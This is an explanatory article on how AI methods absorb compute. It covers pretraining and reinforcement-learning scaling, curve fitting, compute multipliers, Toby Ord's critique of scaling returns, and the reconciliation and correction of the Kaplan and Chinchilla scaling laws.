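# Returns to compute in AI: what makes a scaling paradigm able to absorb more, and how the gains are measured

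## What does it mean for an AI method to absorb compute?

Building a modern AI system takes a very large amount of calculation, or *compute*. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, or in hours of chip use. An AI method absorbs compute if, within the amounts available at a given time, using more keeps producing worthwhile gains in capability. Some methods have kept improving as compute grew by many orders of magnitude, while others levelled off early.

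### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, using numbers called parameters that training adjusts. Developers use compute to train the model and then to run it, and compute for running it is called inference compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads, and running the trained model takes about two. The largest model in the paper had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest dataset had 23 billion tokens, so training that model on one pass over the dataset would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from it would take about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, so about 70 million answers would use as much compute as the training run.

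Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token across a huge body of text and code, and training adjusts its parameters to improve those predictions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People in the field often call everything after pretraining, including RL, "post-training". *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

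Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that developers kept out of the training data. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems with automatic tests, and the score is often the share of tasks solved. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so measuring the gains from extra RL requires benchmarks or something like them.

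A *paradigm* is a broad way of turning compute into capability, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning when the model is used. A *recipe* is one version of a paradigm, with a specific architecture, training method, settings and data. A recipe can stop benefiting from more compute while its paradigm still benefits, and people arguing about whether "scaling" has ended often conflate the two.

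### Three conditions and a date

An AI method absorbs compute if its performance keeps rising with more compute, the rise occurs at budgets someone can afford now, and the gain is worth its cost.

To show that performance rises with compute, researchers plot it over a range of budgets. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power law, with every tenfold increase in compute cutting it by the same percentage. They saw no flattening at the upper end, but noted that the curve must flatten eventually because no model can predict natural text perfectly. The trend also requires model size, data and compute to grow together. When they enlarged the model and held the dataset fixed, the gains shrank. By their fit, a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data to avoid a penalty. A claim that performance keeps rising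 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were allowed to grow.

Whether a developer can carry out a larger training run depends on its supply of chips as well as its money. The article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the news publication Transformer uses GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, as an example. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year and that such a run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have occupied around half the company's chips for three months, when it also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. The scaling curve may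 well have continued to 10^27 FLOP, but OpenAI didn't have enough spare chips to test this.

The least technical of the three conditions is that a gain must be worth its cost. In an older projection by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%, and raising it to $1 billion lifts the rate only to about 80%. Each additional percentage point costs $9 million in the first step and $180 million in the second. But CSET also observed that shrinking gains may still justify rising costs, since a small improvement sometimes unlocks a valuable or dangerous ability.

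OpenAI's history fits that observation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99, good enough for fluent conversation, and GPT-4 at about 0.91, where step-by-step reasoning became productive. What he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. These differences in loss are small, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. So a developer has to decide whether a lower loss is worth the money without knowing exactly which abilities it will bring.

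Whether a method meets this criterion therefore depends on the date, because computing budgets and training data change. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about elevenfold in two years. Larger text collections allow larger models to be trained before they overfit, meaning that they fit the training text at some expense to their predictions on new text. The collection that Kaplan and colleagues used was large enough for models of up to about a billion parameters, and their largest models began to overfit it mildly.

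Recipes also change, sometimes abruptly. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then they found techniques for training "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and post-training could make good use of far more compute. A judgment in 2023 that post-training absorbed little compute would have been right, but only for the recipes of that time.

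### Level and slope

How well a recipe performs at one compute budget is separate from how much it gains from a larger one. Suppose recipe P scores 40 on a benchmark with one unit of compute and gains 1 point for every tenfold increase, while recipe Q scores 30 and gains 8 points for the same increase.

| Compute (units) | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 41 | 38 |
| 26.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
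| 100 | 42 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 54 |

If x is the number of tenfold increases, the scores are equal when 40 + x = 30 + 8x, which gives x = 10/7, or about 1.43. Ten to the power 1.43 is about 27, so Q overtakes P at about 27 units. A laboratory with ten units should use P, and one with a hundred should use Q. A laboratory that has ten today and expects a hundred in two years should perhaps use Q too.

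Comparing two recipes at a single budget shows only their levels. To measure slope, researchers must run both at several budgets, and even then they know the slope only over the range they tried; Q might flatten at 50 units. Real recipes do differ in slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a steeper fitted curve for a modern transformer (exponent −0.093) than for an LSTM, an older kind of network (−0.067). Many design changes hardly matter. When Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent.

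### From hand-built knowledge to measured curves

The best-known argument for slope is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton saw one pattern recur over seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first but later plateaus, and a more general method that uses much more computation eventually wins. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, with search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s.

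Hand-built knowledge corresponds to recipe P in the worked example. Sutton argues that researchers keep choosing it because they treat their available compute as constant, although massively more becomes available over a slightly longer time than a typical project. He names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", but his cases don't support a claim that strong. They were selected in hindsight and come without scaling curves or compute budgets, so they show only that general methods won at the scales people eventually reached. Sutton also grants that some built-in structure remains, such as convolution and certain invariances in modern vision networks.

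A year later, Kaplan and colleagues published curves comparing transformers with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can use every earlier token in its context (the stretch of text it is given) directly. With the same data and context length, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as the transformers did, but could not match them on later tokens. The transformers improved steadily with size at every position except the first. The recurrent networks thus gained less from a long context, and a test on short passages would have missed the difference.

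In the same study, Kaplan and colleagues also tested recurrent transformers, which reuse the same parameters several times. These performed slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse for the same amount of compute. Plotting performance against parameter count instead of compute would therefore have led someone with a fixed compute budget to choose the wrong design.

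### Competition for the next unit of compute

Even if pretraining still improves with compute, a developer with a limited stock of chips has to compare it with other uses for them, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, or experiments. A paradigm can meet every part of the criterion and still receive no compute because another gives larger gains from the same chips.

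In a 2025 post quoted by Transformer, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was not dead, "it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Log-linear means that each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew explained that diminishing returns are built into pretraining and that the next big run has to wait years for a new data centre. Reasoning, he said, was a new technique with an "overhang" of unused compute, data and efficiency improvements, and could advance in months.

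Diminishing returns give a new paradigm this advantage. Suppose a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in the compute C used on one paradigm. The next unit of compute then adds about b/(2.3 × C) points, so the gain per unit falls as C grows, even though the score follows a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If two paradigms have the same b, and one has so far received a hundredth of the other's compute, the next unit used there adds a hundred times as many points.

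Epoch AI illustrated this with a model that has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and would add $4 million to the bill rather than $400 million. Epoch AI inferred that OpenAI therefore focused on post-training a smaller model, and so used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its predecessor from February 2025. The dollar amounts are rough, and the size of the saving depends on the benchmark. Post-training also had limits at the time, since OpenAI probably lacked the data, experiments and time to scale it further.

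Such an advantage shrinks as spending on post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending would rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, and tripling post-training compute would then cost as much as tripling pretraining compute. "Catch up" plausibly refers to this point, when reasoning is as expensive to improve as pretraining and pretraining is worth spending on again.

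"It cannot absorb more" and "something else pays better now" look alike from outside, because in both cases developers stop making bigger pretraining runs. They differ in what happens when somebody does spend the money. GPT-4.5 is a useful case, since OpenAI did spend it, and many people took the disappointing result as proof that scaling was over. Figures from Kaplan's 2026 post, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, suggest otherwise. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 against 0.904 for the earlier GPT-4o, and scored 137 against 127 on AECI, Anthropic's internal index that combines many benchmarks. So the larger model was better on both measures. But the reasoning model o3, with a loss of 0.902, almost the same as GPT-4o's, scored 149. Pretraining had bought something, and reasoning had bought more. (The comparison is not a clean one, as the three models differ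 in more than the compute spent on each stage.)

Later results also make the slowdown look more like a pause than exhaustion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published losses as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

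Even if the acceleration is real, it does not show that the gains came only from applying more compute to the old recipe. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to the combination of long-term research and compute investment. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, under a tenth of the compute for the run that had been out of OpenAI's reach in 2025. Pretraining was plainly not finished as a paradigm, but it is harder to say how much of its recovery came from compute.

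### What can stop the gains

A curve may flatten for any of four reasons. Compute may be so short that nobody can afford the next point on the curve. Data may run out as the model grows. The algorithm may be unable to use what it is given, as LSTMs are with the later parts of a long context. Finally, the test may stop registering improvement, because a model that already solves nearly every task has almost no room to score higher, even if it becomes much more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

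## How is the return to extra compute expressed as a number?

Researchers measure the return to compute by running a recipe at several compute budgets, fitting a curve to the results and reading the gain off the curve. Three formulas for this curve are in common use. They can be nearly indistinguishable over the budgets tested but give very different predictions for larger ones.

### Three curve shapes

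For pretraining loss, researchers usually fit a power law with a floor. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes it as

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

where L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer spends. K is the size of the removable part of the loss at one unit of compute, and the exponent κ (kappa) sets how fast that part shrinks. With κ at 0.1, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute leaves 79% of the removable part. The formula assumes that the developer splits each budget between model size and data in the best proportion.

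A second option is a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

S = a + b × log10(C)

Here S is a score, a is the score at one unit of compute, and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Ho and colleagues model general capability this way. The line has no upper limit, which is fine for an open-ended index but not for a percentage, since a percentage score can't exceed 100.

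The S-curve does have an upper limit, and researchers fit it to scores from reinforcement learning, among other things. One common version is

S = F + (A − F) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

F is the score at which the curve starts, and A is the score at which it levels off. M is the compute at which the score is halfway between F and A, and s sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a developer has test scores at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. The table gives one curve of each kind that fits them. The straight line starts at 40 and gains 6 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The power law describes the error rate (100 minus the score), with a floor of 20, a removable part of 40 and an exponent of 0.077. The S-curve rises from 34 towards a ceiling of 58, with a midpoint at 10 units and a steepness of 0.48.

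| Compute (units) | Straight line | Power law with floor | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 46 | 46.5 | 46 |
| 100 | 52 | 51.9 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 60.3 | 57.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 76 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 88 | 70.3 | 58.0 |
| Limit | none | 80 | 58 |

Up to 100 units, the curves differ by at most half a point. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 2 points, so the developer could not tell which curve was right. At a million units, the predictions range from 58% to 76%.

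The curves agree at small scale because a power law with a small exponent is nearly straight on a logarithmic compute axis until compute has grown by several orders of magnitude, and an S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. A good fit over two orders of magnitude is therefore weak evidence about the next four, and a ceiling estimated from such a fit is unreliable.

### Marginal return, return per tenfold and elasticity

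There are three ways to state the return shown by a curve. The marginal return is the gain from one more unit of compute. The return per tenfold increase is the gain from multiplying compute by ten. Elasticity is the percentage change in the measure for a 1% change in compute.

| | Power law with floor (fall in loss) | Straight line (rise in score) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal return | κ × (L − E) / C | b / (2.3 × C) |
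| Return per tenfold | (1 − 10^(−κ)) × (L − E) | b |
| Elasticity | −κ × (L − E) / L | b / (2.3 × S) |

On an S-curve the return per tenfold is largest around the midpoint and shrinks towards zero near the ceiling.

The exponent κ is the same size as the elasticity of the loss only when the floor is zero, though people often quote it as if it were the elasticity. With a loss of 3, a floor of 2 and an exponent of 0.1, only a third of the loss is removable, so the elasticity is −0.033 and tenfold compute cuts the loss by about 7%. Without the floor, the same exponent would give a cut of 21%. Once the loss has fallen to 2.2, the elasticity is −0.009, although the exponent has not changed.

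So the floor matters a great deal, but nobody outside the companies can work it out for the newest models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI lists the unknown lowest achievable value among the weaknesses of its loss measure.

The return per tenfold is the most useful of the three measures for dividing a compute budget. Suppose several uses of compute each add to a score in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute they receive. The best split equalises their marginal returns, b/(2.3 × C), where b is a use's return per tenfold and C is its compute, so each use should receive compute in proportion to its b. Toby Ord applies this rule in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays on scaling. He offers 3:1:2 as a possible ratio between pretraining, reinforcement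 learning and inference, and expects pretraining's share to decline as high-quality text runs out. On this view, a company would rarely stop scaling any of the three.

### An exponent of 0.05

In a 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for compute at 0.050, assuming no floor on the loss. Tenfold compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. A hundredfold increase cuts it by 21% and a thousandfold increase by 29%.

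Inverting the formula gives the compute needed to reach a target loss. Lu shows that this compute scales as the removable loss to the power −1/κ. When κ is 0.05, halving the removable loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

The marginal return falls much faster than the loss does. At ten times the budget, one more unit of compute lowers the loss by about an eleventh as much as it did at the original budget. The elasticity stays at −0.05, but multiplying it by the percentage increase in compute gives an accurate estimate only when the increase is small. Going from one unit to ten is a 900% increase, and multiplying 900 by 0.05 would suggest a 45% cut in loss, about four times the true figure.

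### Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*

Ord used these numbers in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, January 2025) to argue that the scaling laws, read carefully, show very poor returns. Many people had credited the same laws for AI's remarkably fast improvement.

Ord begins with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on hard high-school mathematics problems rises in a straight line with compute, both in training and when the model is used. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take that as a sign that a problem is intractable or that a method is close to brute force. The GPT series follows a similar pattern, with each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then to GPT-4 taking about 70 times as much compute. Ord remarks that in any other field people would expect 70 times the resources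 to produce a perceptible improvement.

Ord argues that the 2020 scaling charts look better than they should because both axes are logarithmic and the plotting software stretched them until the line ran from corner to corner. Any power law would look like that, however shallow. On the compute chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The power is 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Algorithms that computer scientists regard as tractable rarely have powers above 3.

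Two further steps in Ord's essay are weaker. He reads the curve in the later "Chinchilla" study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) as worse than a power law because it bends away from a straight line even on log-log axes. But text is partly unpredictable, which sets a floor on the loss, so the total can flatten this way even if the removable part follows a perfect power law. Ord also holds that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the power law and leave the scaling behaviour unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

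Ord softens his criticism in the essay's conclusion. He grants that progress over time has been impressive and that the scaling laws are unusually smooth and long-lasting, and he calls the result "poor but predictable scaling". He says people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who led the push for scale at OpenAI and Anthropic, were impressed anyway because there was a lot of room to increase spending, and a system able to do much of the world's work would justify enormous costs. He adds that if present methods are this inefficient, a far more efficient one may exist, since people learn without reading the whole internet.

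### Replies to Ord

Loss is a logarithm, so whether halving it counts as a small achievement depends on the units. At a loss of 6, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.25% (as a geometric average), and at a loss of 3 about 5%. The same millionfold increase in compute has therefore doubled Ord's "accuracy" and multiplied the typical probability by twenty, but neither figure measures what the model can do.

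Capability can rise while the loss barely changes, as it did from GPT-4o to o3. But IT之家 reported that Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, so they don't make the returns to pretraining better than Ord described.

A stronger reply is that a small fall in loss can open up a valuable task. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when an upgrade to a model at a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. GPT-4 had stood at about 0.91. On a curve with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, moving from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute, roughly half of one of the seventyfold steps that Ord described. (This is only an illustration. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, where the exponent and floor may be quite different, and its algorithms improved in the meantime.)

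The same reasoning could apply to compute spent on a single answer. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem where a $100 query fails, but does not settle whether this is true. If such thresholds exist, a further increase in compute might bring a large gain, but the scaling law cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

Computing also became more efficient while budgets grew. Lu separates the amount of computation in the scaling law from the energy and time needed to carry it out, and argues that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. His formula can be applied to a developer who uses the same physical resources every year for ten years and counts all the resulting compute towards the model. With an exponent of 0.063, the removable loss falls by about 14% if efficiency stays constant and by about 25%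 if it doubles every two years. Greater efficiency therefore moves a developer along the curve faster without making the curve steeper.

Finally, the value of a model might grow as fast as its cost. In the thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ben West pointed to charts from OpenAI in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. If a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, then more than doubling the cost to complete it cancels the gain. West found that implausible as a general rule.

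Ord was sceptical of the revenue chart. If tripling compute caused revenue to triple, the exponent linking them would have to be almost exactly 1 and stay there while the industry moved from pretraining to reasoning. He thought it more likely that growing revenue lets OpenAI buy more compute. That seems right, but West's question remains open, because a chart of compute and revenue rising together cannot show what revenue would have been with less compute.

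Ord's arithmetic still holds. Along a fixed curve, each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, and spending cannot multiply forever. Whether the next step is worth buying depends on the value of the added capability, which an exponent for loss does not measure. People who plan training runs already know how steep the curve is. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line post on gwern.net, argues that returns have always diminished, and that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power law predicts. By that standard, a claim that scaling has stalled needs a measured shortfall from the curve.

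In February 2026, Ord wrote that adding chips was "running out of steam" for pretraining and soon would be for the other paradigms, though he expected an appreciable slowdown only from 2027. OpenAI's falling losses in 2026 are hard to reconcile with his claim about pretraining, unless the curve is a measurement artefact, as Ord suspects, or the gains came mostly from better algorithms and data.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

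The formulas so far describe one recipe. To compare two recipes, researchers ask how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the compute-equivalent gain, or compute multiplier, as the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs. If the old recipe takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 10^24, the multiplier is 3.

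Effective compute is the multiplier times the compute spent, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP with the new recipe has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much to match it. Forecasters use effective compute to measure gains from hardware and ideas in the same unit. For example, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses it to discuss how much progress a company might make in the first year after AI takes over its research.

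*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models capability as Y = F(A × C), where Y is the length of task a model can complete half the time, A is the multiplier, C is training compute, and F is some smooth function. Better algorithms enter only through A, so tripling A has the same effect on Y as tripling C. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, better algorithms therefore shift the whole curve to the left without changing its shape.

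### Where effective compute breaks down

In the earlier example, recipe P scores 40 points plus 1 for each tenfold increase in compute, and recipe Q scores 30 plus 8 for each tenfold increase. Because they improve at different rates, Q's multiplier over P is meaningless unless the budget is stated. With 100 units of compute, Q scores 46, and P would need a million units to match it, so the multiplier is 10,000. With 10 units, Q scores 38, which P would reach with a hundredth of a unit, so the multiplier is 0.001.

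The multiplier also changes with compute for real recipes, though less dramatically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats it as a function of compute. Epoch AI reads the paper's curves as giving transformers a multiplier over LSTMs of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The multiplier also depends on the reference recipe. In that analysis, a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, has a roughly constant multiplier of 2 over an ordinary transformer. Its multiplier over an LSTM keeps growing as training runs get larger, even without new algorithms.

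Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. When the same researchers measured each change between their LSTM and their modern transformer on its own, the product of the multipliers was 21.7, but the two complete recipes differed by a factor of only 7.9. They suggest that components work best with the others they were designed for, so replacing one at a time exaggerates its importance.

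The multiplier fails worst when the old recipe has a ceiling. If the old recipe follows the S-curve from the first table and the new one follows the power law, the old recipe needs about 1.3 times as much compute as the new one to score 55, 5 times as much to score 57, and about 400 times as much to score 57.9. The old recipe's ceiling is 58, so no amount of compute lets it match the new one's score of 60, and the multiplier there is infinite or, strictly, undefined.

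The multiplier is infinite only because it is measured against the old recipe. Measured in the new recipe's own compute, the gain is modest, since going from 57 to 60 takes less than eight times the compute. The infinite result also depends on the old recipe's ceiling being real. If the developer had fitted a straight line to the old recipe's first three scores, the same new score of 60 would have produced a finite multiplier.

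For pretraining, researchers can train an old and a new recipe at several scales and compare their scaling curves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* found no comparable function of compute for the training behind reasoning models. That training depends on the pretraining before it, and very small models may succeed too rarely to learn from their successes. The old and new recipes may therefore have no shared range of scales in which to compare them.

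## How are the returns to pretraining compute measured?

The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat with different settings, so researchers measure the return to pretraining compute on small runs and extrapolate to large ones. They train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, find the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget, and fit a curve to those losses. Then they train a larger model and compare its loss with the curve's prediction.

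### The procedure

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. On a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the model's size must therefore halve the training text. A very small model cannot make full use of the text, and a very large one is trained on too little of it, so a plot of loss against model size at one budget is U-shaped. The bottom of the U marks the best split of compute between model size and data.

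In the best-known example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. In the "IsoFLOP" method, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, fitted a parabola to each budget's U-shaped loss curve, and took the model size at its lowest point. A line through the nine best sizes, on logarithmic axes, gave a best size proportional to C^0.49, where C is compute. A second method used whole training curves. They trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, which gave a best size proportional to C^0.50.

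For the third method they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A and B set the sizes of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. This method estimated that the optimal model size grows as C^0.46. All three results imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

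Hoffmann's team then tested the recommendation. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, but the fits put the best size for that much compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%. The two models also differed slightly in optimiser and tokenizer, and DeepMind had no comparable runs at intermediate scales. The test therefore supports training smaller models on more data, but it can't determine the exponents precisely.

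### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following their law would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, both would grow about 3.2 times. Many developers favoured larger models over more data. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

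Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 study had used the same long schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 result, then changed one part of the set-up at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for model size on one of their two datasets.

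| Set-up, with each change added to the last | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size (and drop the decay) | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models needed extra text to get through it. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly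 with compute. Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind had suspected as the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion, mostly by simulation. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for models as small as those of 2020, and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, as the 2020 study had. A fit to these curves gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5 for large models. Pearce and Song attribute the discrepancy mainly to the parameter count, whereas Porian and colleagues also needed the warmup and the tuning to explain it. The accounts differ partly because they start from different figures. The 2020 study measured an exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 for batch size, and Pearce and Song reproduce only the adjusted figure.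 In both accounts the distortions are large in small models and fade in large ones, so the exponent fitted to small models was too high for large ones.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The 2022 study also had a mistake. Its third method implied a different split from the other two, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate that method in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They reconstructed the data from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their fit to 240 of these runs gave noticeably different constants.

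| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The same mistake produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's paper also rounded β, the exponent on data size, to 0.28. With 100 billion tokens of data, the rounding alone inflates the part of the loss attributed to limited data by 13%, or about 0.04.

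At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula with the new constants gives a best model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, very close to the real Chinchilla. With the old constants, it gives 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 59 tokens per parameter instead of 18. Besiroglu's team put the old ratio at roughly 70, but the ratio depends on the budget. From about 3 × 10^25 FLOP upwards, the old constants even give predicted losses below 1.8172, the lower limit on loss in the corrected fit.

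With the correction, all three methods now support scaling model size and data equally. The individual constants are still imprecise. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value, and the fit stays accurate only because errors in the constants partly cancel.

### What tenfold compute buys

The best split of a compute budget C minimises the formula subject to 6 × N × D = C. The best N then grows as C to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.513 with the corrected constants, and the best D grows as C to the power 0.487. The model-size penalty therefore shrinks as C to the power −0.513 × 0.348, and the data penalty as C to the power −0.487 × 0.366. Both exponents equal −0.178, so the whole reducible loss falls with that exponent. Ten to the power −0.178 is 0.66, so ten times as much compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

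| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.488 | 2.306 |
| 10^22 | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.324 | 2.141 |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 566 billion | 0.215 | 2.032 |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
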